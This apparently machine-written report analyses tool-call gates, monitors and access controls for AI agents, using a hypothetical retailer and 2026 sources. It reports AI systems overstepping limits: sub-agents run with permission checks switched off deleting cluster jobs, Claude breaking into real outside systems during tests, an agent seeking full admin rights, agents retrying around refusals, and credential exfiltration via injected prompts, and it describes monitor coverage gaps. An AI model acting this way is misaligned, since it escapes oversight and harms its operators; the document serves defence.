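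## What tool-call gates show about which resources matter

A tool-call gate records every call that passes through it, whereas a decoy credential produces a record only when someone tries to use it. After a fortnight, the retailer would have tens of thousands of entries about what its agents requested. How far it can use that log to identify its sensitive assets depends on what information the gate has when it makes a decision.

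### One call, step by step

To find the order for the broken lamp, the support agent's model writes a call to the tool "look up order" with the argument 4471. The gate checks the call and who is asking before the database receives the request, so it doesn't have the order itself. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a gateway between agents and tools that identifies who is asking from a signed token, which can include the user's identity and role. Rules can also refer to the call's arguments and to circumstances such as the time of day.

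The gate then applies its rules. AWS's gateway allows a call only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The retailer has a rule that lets the support agent look up an order if the clerk it works for is handling that customer's case. This rule permits the call for order 4471, but order 4472 belongs to a colleague's case, so no rule permits that call and the gate refuses it. AWS warns companies not to rely on instructions in the agent's prompt to enforce these limits, because hostile text can manipulate a model but can't change a fixed rule outside it.

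AWS recommends that agents wait for a person's approval before taking actions that change something, such as writing to a database, sending an email or moving money. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate that works this way. The gate suspends the agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer decides, and shows the reviewer the tool's name, the full arguments and the signs of risk it found.

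Finally, the gate writes a log entry. Four of the retailer's might look like this (all invented):

| Who asked | Tool and argument | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, for a clerk | Look up order: 4471 | Permit for the clerk's own cases | Allow |
| Support agent, for the same clerk | Look up order: 4472 | No rule permits it | Refuse |
| Support agent, for the same clerk | Edit wiki page: "Returns" | Edits need approval | Hold |
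| Coding agent, for a developer | Run command: query stock-02 | Permit for developers | Allow |

Yuan and colleagues' gate also signs each log entry and links it mathematically to the previous one, so an auditor can detect whether anyone has altered an old entry. This makes the log better evidence of what an agent requested, but adds no information about what happened after the gate approved a request or how much it mattered.

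### What a log-only trial can show

AWS recommends running its gateway in log-only mode before blocking calls, so that the team can check the rules by comparing the gate's decisions on live traffic with the decisions it expected. The log also contains information about the company's systems. In the retailer's 14-day trial, its agents carry out 28,000 tasks and make about 84,000 tool calls.

The log shows some systems that the company had missed. When the coding agent queried stock-02, the argument included the machine's name, which is not among the 460 systems in the register. Network logs might also have revealed the machine, but the gate's entry includes the agent, the developer it worked for and the text of the query, so the security team knows whom to ask. Another entry shows the coding agent sending test results to an outside charting website that nobody had listed as a destination for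 company data.

New tools can also appear without notice. During the second week, an update to the wiki connector adds a "delete page" tool, and the support agent calls it to remove a duplicate. No rule mentions the tool, so the gate records that it would have refused the call. A default refusal draws attention to unfamiliar tools, but it would have flagged a new tool for changing the wiki's background colour in the same way.

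The team can find permissions that are too broad by comparing what each agent is allowed to do with what it did. The support agent's credential covers every order the company has taken, but during the trial the agent opened almost none more than two years old. The head of orders could restrict the credential to recent orders and make exceptions on request. AWS recommends removing unused permissions every quarter. Removing them reduces the harm an agent could do, even if the team doesn't know how harmful each permission was.

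Refusals need more interpretation. Suppose the trial produces 420 would-be refusals, and 390 of them come from clerks covering for colleagues at lunch. The rule was wrong in those 390 cases, because the agent was doing its job. Someone has to read the other 30 individually. AWS suggests an alarm for sudden increases in refusals, which would help catch faulty rules as well as misbehaving agents.

The gate holds an edit to the wiki because somebody decided earlier that edits were risky, so a count of held calls largely reproduces the list of rules. The reviewers' reasons are more informative. For example, a reviewer might reject an edit to a page called "Labels" because the warehouse prints its shipping labels from that page, a fact that wasn't in the register. The retailer therefore asks reviewers for a one-line reason and sends it to the asset owner. A request that expires unanswered gives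 the owner no information about the asset.

During a log-only trial, the retailer can see what an agent does after a call that the rules would have stopped. Some later log entries exist only because that call succeeded, so the number of would-be refusals doesn't predict how many there will be once blocking starts. The calls still run and can do real damage, so the retailer keeps the limits inside its databases switched on throughout the trial and leaves any existing approval steps in place.

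### What a tool call leaves out

A tool's name may describe only the first step of what the tool does. When Anthropic's emergency agent asked another agent for a code fix, the tool call was a message in the company's chat system. A gate's log would have recorded the request as a chat message, like the many that only kept engineers informed. To distinguish the request from those updates, the company would have had to read it and know that its recipient could write code.

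General tools make it harder to tell from the log which resource a call affected. The coding agent's command line can list files, run tests or delete a database, and the log records all three under the tool name "run command". The text of the command helps if it names the database. If the command starts a script, the log includes the script's name but not its contents, which determine the effects.

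A tool call can also affect systems that aren't named in it. When the retailer's coding agent proposes a code change, the gate records a call to the code repository. The tests that come with the change could use the key on the build server to reach the payments database, but the payments database would not appear in the gate's log. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that one action by an agent may have effects across several tools, agents and outside services. Checking the first call isn't enough to control these effects, or work that continues after the check. For example, a second agent may still be carrying out a task that the first has dropped, or a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval.

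Even a precise call to a well-understood tool may not show the harm it would do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines and maintains the requested number of copies of each. An agent with a legitimate tool for changing the number of copies asks to set it to zero in the live system, which is a valid value. Setting it to zero for a test program saves money overnight, but doing so for a retailer's checkout stops customers from buying anything. The two calls differ only in the program's name, so someone has to know what that program does.

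Nor can the company assume that the systems its agents use most are the ones that matter most. Here are the trial's counts for four systems, next to the ratings the team gave them earlier (all invented):

| System | Tool calls recorded in 14 days | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test database of made-up customers | 31,000 | Low |
| Order database | 16,300 | High |
| Public price list | 2,100 | Moderate |
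| Payments database | 0 | High |

The test database gets the most calls because the coding agent runs its tests over and over. If the team reviewed systems in order of use, it would start with this database, whose theft would harm nobody, and leave the payments database until last. Call counts don't measure how much harm a single misuse would do. Once the company knows that, frequency matters too, because a harmful action that agents could take a thousand times a day is more urgent than one they could take once a year.

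### How much an empty log proves

The zero beside the payments database might seem reassuring. Suppose that agents touch some system in one task out of 100,000 on average, and that each task is independent of the others. The chance that a given task doesn't touch it is 0.99999. For 28,000 tasks in a row, the chance is:

0.99999²⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

The system would therefore have about a 76% chance of staying out of the trial's log altogether. Over a full year the agents carry out 730,000 tasks, so the company should expect them to touch it about seven times. The next table gives the same calculation for other rates, with the length of trial that the retailer would need for a 95% chance of seeing the system at least once:

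| Agents touch the system in | Chance that a 14-day trial misses it | Trial needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 1,000 | Almost none | 2 days |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 6% | 15 days |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 76% | 150 days |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | 97% | About 4 years |

If a system doesn't appear in 28,000 tasks, the company can be 95% confident only that agents touch it less often than about once in 9,300 tasks. At 2,000 tasks a day, agents could still be reaching it as often as about once every five days.

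Real tasks aren't independent, which can make the trial less informative. A 14-day trial has only about a 15% chance of including a job that runs on one day each quarter, however many tasks the agents complete. A new model or tool can also change the rates suddenly.

The team can estimate how often new systems will appear by using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. If many systems appear in only one task each, there are probably many more that happened to appear in none. The number of systems that appear in exactly one task, divided by the total number of tasks, is roughly the number of new systems to expect per task. If 14 systems appear in exactly one of the 28,000 tasks, the team can expect about one new system every 2,000 tasks. At the retailer that is one a day, which would be a good reason to extend the trial.

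The method provides no information about systems that agents reach without leaving an entry in the gate's log. For example, a test on the build server could read the payments database a hundred times and the count would remain zero. The team also can't use the method to predict whether a new system will hold sensitive data, such as payroll, or harmless data, such as the lunch menu.

### Where rules about particular resources come from

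A gate can enforce detailed rules about individual resources if somebody gives it the necessary facts. Two designs from 2026 show where those facts come from.

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe software that separates an agent's planning from the execution of its plans and checks four things before each tool runs. *Scope* is the list of tools the agent may use, which the organisation sets as policy. *Impact* is a number that the tool's author assigns: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. *Intent* is the highest impact allowed for the current task, and whoever or whatever starts the task sets it. A routine timer might get 0 and a human operator 1. *Clearance* is a yes or no from an outside service. A call to tool t with parameters p, on behalf of user u, goes ahead only if all three of these conditions hold:

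t ∈ S

I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)

C(t, p, u) = allow

S is scope, I is impact, σ is intent and C is clearance. The organisation can also give a tool its own ceiling, c, and the lower of the two ceilings applies. The agent's model is not involved in any of these decisions.

The impact scores reflect the type of operation, which is a poor guide to harm. Exporting every customer's orders is a read and scores 0, while correcting a typo in the lunch menu is a write and scores 1. A task with an intent of 0 could therefore export the orders but not correct the typo. The score can depend on the parameters, so the export tool's developer could score large exports higher. The developer would first have to know that the table holds personal data and decide how many rows are too many.

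Guerin and Guerin leave such judgements to the clearance service, because they depend on knowledge of the field that an agent framework can't have. A drone operator, for example, knows where its drones may fly. The gate sends the service the tool's name, the parameters and the caller's identity, then follows the service's decision. If the service doesn't respond, the gate blocks the call. At the retailer, the service could look up the asset in the register and check whether its owner has approved the agent. The old refund endpoint has an empty list of approved agents, so the service would refuse clearance. Stock-02 had no entry in the register, so the service should refuse clearance there too and add the machine to the list of assets to investigate.

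*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) relies on each application's developers to describe its resources as a tree. A calendar, for example, might be divided into years, months and days. The developers also write the code that translates each call into the permissions it needs. A permission consists of a resource and an action, such as reading October 2026. AC4A allows an agent's call only if the permissions the user has granted together cover everything the call needs.

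Suppose the retailer arranged its orders by month, and the support agent had permission to read October's. If a customer asks about one order from September and one from October, the call needs permission for both months. AC4A subtracts the permission the agent already has, which leaves September. It then blocks the call until someone grants access to September's orders.

The developers also write the code for the subtraction, which may err on the side of caution by leaving more of the required permissions unmet than it has to. AC4A doesn't interpret the labels. Sharma and Grossman note that it would accept a permission for a month called "Marchuary", which does no harm because no call would ever need it. By the same logic, it would protect the lunch menu and the payroll equally. If a trusted author leaves out a restriction, AC4A can't prevent the resulting misuse. In their example, an agent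 may read this week's calendar but not next week's. One of this week's meetings is labelled "weekly", so the agent can work out part of next week's calendar. Whether that is a mistake depends on how private the meetings are, which only their owner can judge.

A company can still learn a good deal about its assets by introducing such a gate, because the developers have to write down what each application contains before the gate will work. The retailer would learn from the warehouse team's list of tables even if no agent ever called those tables.

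Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes puts some rules in the resource itself. The server that carries out all changes refuses to let any agent delete a program, reduce one to zero copies or change the areas that control the cluster. These limits apply however a request reaches the server. Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works, and an administrator still has to decide which areas agents must not touch and enter their names.

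### What a perfect score against known attacks measures

Yuan and colleagues tested their gate on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. The gate extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories. Several patterns match attempts to insert extra commands into a database query or a command line. Others match text that tells a model to ignore its instructions. The gate then checks the call against the organisation's own policies.

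The researchers took the attacks from earlier tests of agents and from the work of OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The 48 attacks aren't a random sample of all attacks, so the result gives no miss rate for attacks in general. Even if they were, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the gate may miss new variants.

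They also ran 500 harmless calls, and the gate wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries for records meeting one condition "or" another, a pattern that resembles a common attack. At the same rate, the retailer's 6,000 daily calls would produce 72 false alarms, though its mix of calls would be different. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

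None of this measures how much information the gate has about a particular organisation. A general list of patterns can catch an attempt to insert a "delete table" command into a query because the attempt looks much the same at a bank, a hospital and a lamp shop. The list comes closest to identifying assets with 14 file locations where programs usually keep passwords and keys, and 11 types of personal or secret data, such as card numbers. These are sensitive almost everywhere. A request to the old refund endpoint, with a valid token and a believable amount, contains no hostile text and matches none of the patterns. The gate could stop it only if the retailer had written a policy to block it, and the retailer would first have to find out about the endpoint.

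A more useful test for the retailer would start from its register. The team could write one harmful call that looks like everyday work for each of the 38 systems with a high rating of their own. It would then run these calls through the gate in a safe copy of the systems and count how many the gate held or refused. The score would show how much of the company's knowledge the rules reflect, but it would not cover systems missing from the register. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that research tests count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did.

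### Finding a tool's effects in its code

One way to find out what a tool does, without relying on its name or asking anybody, is to analyse its code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that does this automatically. In its example, a tool is described as writing text to a file, but the code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a statistics service over the network. The analysis follows every path through the code and reports both effects. A company working on secret software could then refuse the tool, or at least cut off its network access.

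Analysis before a program runs has to allow for everything the program might do. The example tool takes the file's location as an argument, so the analysis can't rule out a write to any location. Refusing the tool for that reason would make it useless. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual location or network address when it is used. The analysis then checks that every effect is inside a sandbox.

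The researchers compared four arrangements in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, an agent copied a settings file into a software project and later published the project on GitHub. The harmless file contained only debugging options, while the harmful one contained a secret key. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers recorded the agents' sessions once and replayed them under each arrangement:

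| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and Adam and colleagues call the results preliminary. But the results show that knowing a tool's effects improves decisions, because the analysis caught two harmful cases that the fixed sandbox missed.

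The prototype still had to be told what was sensitive. In the GitHub scenario, the two versions differed only in the contents of the file, not in the tools or their effects. The researchers assumed a separate source of policies, which they call an oracle, that forbade sending data over the network when the file held a key. Code analysis established that the tool could send the file, but the oracle's policy determined whether sending it was allowed.

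The analysis also covers only the program itself, not the shell commands, databases and web services where much of what the retailer worries about is found. For the "look up order" tool, it would report a database query but not what the tables contain. The prototype can limit which web domains a tool contacts, but one domain may have both a page for reading posts and one for publishing them. The prototype also works only on tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals.

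Even so, the retailer could use this kind of analysis to improve its graph of reach. If the code of a "write file" tool contains a network connection, the team can draw an arrow to the outside world from every agent that has the tool. With logs alone, the team could add that arrow only after an agent had used the tool.

### Uneven coverage at Anthropic

Logs also omit any activity that nobody recorded. Few companies publish how much of their agents' work they check, but Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes figures. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The details here come from a security blogger's commentary on the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

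Anthropic used two monitors, both language models that read records of internal AI use after the event. Unlike a gate, they couldn't stop a call. One read only what the model wrote, while the other also read what the model had received. Coverage depended heavily on the kind of traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
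| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding-agent software | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If the monitor picks items independently, a harmful call has a one-in-four chance of selection at 25% and a 1-in-500 chance at 0.2%. If an agent made 50 harmful calls in the 0.2% group, the monitor would have about a 10% chance of reading at least one. That chance would reach 95% at about 1,500 harmful calls. After selecting a call, the monitor still has to recognise the problem, and a second stage then filters out false alarms. About 50 sessions a week reached human reviewers.

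It makes sense to check coding agents' significant actions more often than ordinary traffic. But the categories that determine how often actions are checked depend on the software an agent runs in and the kind of output it produces. An agent working on a critical system through unusual software could fall into a category the monitor rarely checks. To sample by possible harm, a company would need to know which asset each call affects and how sensitive that asset is.

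One incident in the report happened where there was no coverage at all. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring didn't cover it. Old instructions led the agent to start several sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and these weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs that were running or waiting to run on the cluster. Anthropic found out about the agents when people noticed the missing jobs.

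Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record of what the agent did. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks. Another commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the case under the heading "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". The company evidently knew that the cluster was sensitive but hadn't made sure that every agent working there was monitored. The monitors' records couldn't reveal this gap because unmonitored agents don't appear in them.

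Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use with its frontier models, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published later in August. The post doesn't specify how much of the added traffic the monitors sample.

Complete records wouldn't be enough, because somebody has to search them. After Anthropic learned that its models might have had unintended internet access during cyber-security tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed and a fourth incident, which dated from January. thezvi doubts Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, because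 nobody had noticed the open internet access until events at OpenAI prompted the review.

The retailer can look for gaps in the gate's coverage by comparing its log with the logs of the systems behind it, beginning with the 60 systems whose own or effective rating is high. For the order database, the gate recorded 16,300 calls during the trial, and each call should cause one query. If the database's log shows 16,900 queries from the machines that run the agents, about 600 of them bypassed the gate. The retailer could start by checking the old script that contains the database password.

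## Whether gating only buys time

Even if 600 queries can reach the order database in a fortnight without passing the gate, the gate may be worth running because it prevents some harm while the retailer finds its sensitive systems and protects them properly. Some people argue that a gate can do no more than that.

### The argument and the people who dispute it

The argument has three premises:

1. A gate stops only the harmful calls that its rules cover.
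2. Agents and systems keep changing, so some sensitive assets are always missing from the rules.
3. If agents work for long enough, one of them will make a harmful call to a missing asset.

On this view, serious harm is only a matter of time unless the company finds the asset and protects it at the resource.

Much of the support for this comes from Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a guide for security teams. Anthropic separates measures that make an attack tedious, such as rate limits and codes sent by text message, from hard barriers, such as tokens that expire and network paths that don't exist. Tedious measures discourage human attackers but do much less against AI that can work through every step. Anthropic adds that nobody can defend systems they don't know about. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust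 for AI Agents Framework* highlights the same distinction, testing any control by whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious.

Anthropic's guide is about attackers, however, and doesn't list tool-call gates among the weak measures. A gate can either make an action tedious or block it. If a tired clerk approves a payment the third time an agent asks, the gate only made the payment tedious. But an agent whose tools include no way to pay anyone can't pay through them, however often it tries.

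Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* argues the reverse, that other measures buy time until a default-deny gate checks the tool call. It presents this gate, which refuses any call that no rule permits, as the protection that still works when the others fail, even if the model misbehaves or has read hostile instructions. O'Reilly's *Beyond prompt injection* also places security at the point of action. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* puts default-deny gateways at the fourth of five maturity levels, which suggests that AWS does not see them as a stopgap, although it sells such a gateway.

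The two sides have different kinds of rules in mind. A gate with a list of forbidden actions leaves an asset that nobody has listed unprotected, while a gate with a list of permitted actions puts that asset off limits by default. But one broad permission can still expose the asset. The retailer's coding agent could query the unlisted machine stock-02 because a rule allowed it to run commands.

The third premise is true of almost any control, including those at the resource. The break-ins during cyber-security tests that Anthropic disclosed in July happened because someone had left a gap in a supposedly hard barrier. A company therefore has to ask how often each control will fail and how long it needs to work. A gate that reduces a certain kind of harm from once a year to once a century only buys time, but the company will probably have retired the system before the harm next occurs.

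### Gates that do lasting work

Some rules limit a known effect on any asset. If an administrator removes the delete action from the retailer's database connector, as Clinton recommends, no agent can use the connector to delete any table, including one that everyone has forgotten. Nobody has to update the rule when the company adds a table or switches to a new model.

Approval for payments works similarly. The retailer pays money out through a few known routes, so a rule that holds every payment above £50 for approval also covers suppliers the retailer hasn't dealt with yet. O'Reilly recommends that decisions no fixed rule can settle go to human review above a threshold, and that the resulting actions be reversible.

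A gate that uses a language model can also compare a request with the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each of its coding agent's tool calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When someone at Anthropic asked the agent for read-only access to billing, the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch without needing a sensitivity rating for the account. Anthropic chose this example from its successes, so it shows that such a gate can work without an asset list, but not how often it does.

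The argument therefore holds for rules about particular assets but is too strong for rules about effects. Someone still has to think of an effect before the retailer can write a rule about it. Deleting and paying are obvious, but editing the wiki page that the warehouse uses to print its shipping labels is not, and the retailer can't write a lasting rule against it until someone explains what the page does.

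### What the delay costs

How much a temporary gate helps depends on what the company does while it is running. Suppose the retailer's agents make one harmful call every 10 days, on average, to sensitive systems that have no protection of their own (all figures are invented). The gate stops 90% of these calls, so one gets through about every 100 days. Meanwhile, the security team checks the ratings of 25 systems a week and gives those systems their own protection. At that pace, the team needs 18.4 weeks, or about 129 days, to cover the 460 known systems.

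If the team takes the systems in no particular order, the risk falls evenly to zero and averages half its starting level. The expected number of harmful calls that get through is:

0.01 × 129 / 2 ≈ 0.645

When events happen independently and λ is the expected number of them, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. Here that is about 48%.

The team can do much better by changing the order. Suppose the 60 systems with a high own or effective rating carry 80% of the risk, and the team protects them first. That takes 2.4 weeks, or 16.8 days, in which the risk falls from 0.01 to 0.002 a day. The other 400 take 112 days, in which it falls from 0.002 to zero. Multiplying the average risk in each period by its length gives:

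0.006 × 16.8 + 0.001 × 112 ≈ 0.213

The chance of at least one harmful call getting through is now about 19%. The next table compares these plans with others:

| Plan | Period | Expected harmful calls that get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 365 days | 3.65 | 97% |
| Gate alone | 129 days | 1.29 | 72% |
| No gate, 60 riskiest systems first | 129 days | 2.13 | 88% |
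| Gate, systems in no particular order | 129 days | 0.65 | 48% |
| Gate, 60 riskiest systems first | 129 days | 0.21 | 19% |

A gate is nearly certain to let something through within a year if nobody follows it up with repairs. But the company would be unwise to start the repairs without a gate, because the systems would be exposed until they were repaired.

None of these plans protects the estimated 40 systems that are missing from the register. If those systems receive harmful calls at the same average rate as the known ones, agents make about 0.0087 harmful calls to them a day. If the gate stops 90% of these calls too, the chance of at least one getting through in a year is 27%. If the gate's rules don't cover these systems at all, the chance is 96%. The company faces the same risk again the following year.

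### Assumptions behind the 19%

Much depends on the gate stopping 90% of harmful calls, and published figures for real checks vary widely. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers might take more care at work, since the projects weren't the testers' own. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic earlier reported that the gate missed 17% of real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

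BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much worse results. The test used 128 prompts, of varying specificity, for maintenance jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services. The gate missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. Another Claude model did most of the grading, with some human checks, and the agent ran on an older model than those Anthropic offered by August.

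Putting each of these figures into the retailer's best plan gives:

| Check | Harmful calls missed | Chance of at least one getting through |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's gate, as assumed | 10% | 19% |
| Classifier in Anthropic's experiment | 11% | 21% |
| Classifier on earlier real cases | 17% | 30% |
| Classifier in the outside test | 81% | 82% |
| Paid testers | 86% | 84% |

The tests measured different things, so the table can't predict how the retailer's gate would perform. But it does show that a company shouldn't plan around 90% before testing its own gate on its own tasks.

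The calculation also assumes that the gate has an independent 10% chance of missing each call. But if the gate uses fixed rules and none covers the refund endpoint, it misses every harmful call to that endpoint. Two checks in a row may also share weaknesses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 commands. The testers caught only six of those, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding human approval to that classifier would therefore have helped less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

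Another assumption is that an agent gives up after a refusal. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* warns of attacks designed to succeed through persistence, but agents can also persist without an attacker. Anthropic found that they often look for another way when they can't complete a task. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an agent making up to three attempts would succeed 27% of the time, and the retailer's 19% would become 44%. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The retailer could suspend the agent instead.

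Finally, the calculation assumes that every system takes equally long to protect and that protected systems are perfectly safe. Important systems usually take longer because more programs depend on them. If the team could protect only six of the 60 riskiest systems a week, the whole project would take 182 days. The chance of at least one harmful call getting through would be 41% if the team protected the riskiest systems first, compared with 60% if it protected systems in no particular order.

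### What to do with the time

Lasting protection comes from changing credentials, networks and the systems themselves. Credentials are a good place to begin, because one forgotten password can undo the other work. OpenAI describes a system in which each task starts with a token tied to the agent, the person who asked and the purpose. The agent's software exchanges that token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one action. For the broken lamp, the support agent would get a credential that lets it read only order 4471 for ten minutes. Anyone who found that credential on a wiki page the next morning couldn't use it. The password in the old script never expires and gives access to every order.

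It's safer still if the agent never holds the credential. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point* describes an internal Anthropic exercise in which an agent sent cloud credentials out of the company in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt looked like ordinary task instructions, so a gate that searched for hostile text would not have blocked it. Clinton says agents wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic as of July 2026. He says the company can do this safely mainly because the agents work in temporary machines separated from its production keys and a person reviews the code before it goes in.

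OpenAI's examples of limits placed close to the effect are payment systems that enforce a maximum amount and code repositories that block unsafe changes. In one of its scenarios, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains hidden instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both actions, and the agent's credential should let it propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time, but the harm doesn't reach production.

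The retailer could cap the old refund endpoint at £1,000 a day for every caller except finance's quarterly job. An agent stuck in a loop, issuing a £40 refund every minute, would then hit the limit after 25 minutes. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the loss would be £30,000 instead of about £1.7 million.

A default-deny policy on outbound traffic lets agents send data only to destinations the company has chosen. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The traffic has to pass through a proxy that the agent's environment can't reconfigure or bypass.

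The retailer can apply the same rule inside its own network, so that the agents' machines can connect only to systems in the register. Those machines then can't connect directly to the 40 missing systems, even though nobody has found those systems yet. This is the best reply to the second premise, because the company needs to know only which systems its agents use. Each refused connection may also reveal a system to add to the register. But an agent may still reach an unlisted system through a permitted one, and agents on staff laptops may connect from elsewhere on the network.

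Separating systems narrows the first gap. Anthropic recommends that each service accept connections only from callers named in its policy, so that a compromised build server can't query a production database. At the retailer, the payments database would refuse the build server even if the server presented a valid key. Anthropic also advises companies to decommission systems they no longer use, and suggests that a model with access to code and traffic logs could list endpoints that nothing calls. However, the refund endpoint would wrongly appear on that list for most of each quarter.

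### Anthropic's hardening programme

Few companies have described how much work this takes, but Anthropic published an account of its own effort in August 2026. The effort began in early April, when the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview had become a target worth attacking, and internal use of agents had outgrown the existing access controls and monitoring. Anthropic made hardening a company-wide goal that could take priority over other work, including research.

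The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and shared services, and tightened the isolated environments where its programs run.

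About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The exit criteria are worth copying, because without them a team can return to its normal work before the job is finished.

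A company can spend months on hardening and still leave out a whole category of systems. Anthropic says its programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The July incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, where Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration for protection.

Anthropic's response combined temporary and lasting measures. It paused its external cyber evaluations and, briefly, its internal ones. It then gated them with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and had its own models look for ways out. The company hasn't published figures that separate the effects of these measures, so its account is better evidence of the effort involved than of the risk removed.

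### What gating costs

A gate delays work. If the retailer's gate held 2% of its 6,000 daily tool calls, reviewers would get 120 requests a day. Reviewing them would take two hours at a minute each, but if each request waited 20 minutes for a reviewer, the agents would wait a combined 40 hours a day. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run in parallel. With the classifier in place of prompts, Anthropic's agents work nine times longer between interruptions.

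Delay can also make a company less safe. Manual approval slows security patches, and Anthropic considers delay the main risk with patches because AI can turn a published patch into a working attack very quickly. The retailer should give an agent's urgent patches a fast route through the gate, with a reviewer on call.

People also stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One person reviewing all 120 of the retailer's daily requests might reach that point by midday.

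People are more critical of larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that the retailer should ask for approval of whole actions, such as "refund these 30 customers", instead of each step.

If a gate is annoying enough, people will go around it. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 62% have either switched off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Others may turn to unofficial tools, which Clinton says leave no records and usually have no off switch. If a tenth of the retailer's agent work moved to such tools, the gate would miss 19% of harmful calls instead of 10%, and the chance of at least one getting through under the best plan would rise from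 19% to 33%. OpenAI recommends telling people which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, so they have less reason to look for another tool.

Protecting a resource directly interrupts people less than gating access to it, but takes more engineering. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. A small company may reasonably keep gating a minor system for years if protecting the system itself would take more engineering than it's worth.

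### What to fix first, and when a temporary gate has stuck

The retailer should begin with measures that protect assets it hasn't found, such as blocking outbound traffic by default and removing delete actions. It can then take the known systems in order of expected loss per day, divided by the days of work needed to protect them. Scheduling theory shows that this order gives the smallest total expected loss when one team does one job at a time. Here are three of the retailer's systems (figures invented):

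| System | Expected loss per day while unprotected | Days of work | Loss per day ÷ days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old refund endpoint | £200 | 1 | 200 |
| Build server | £100 | 2 | 50 |
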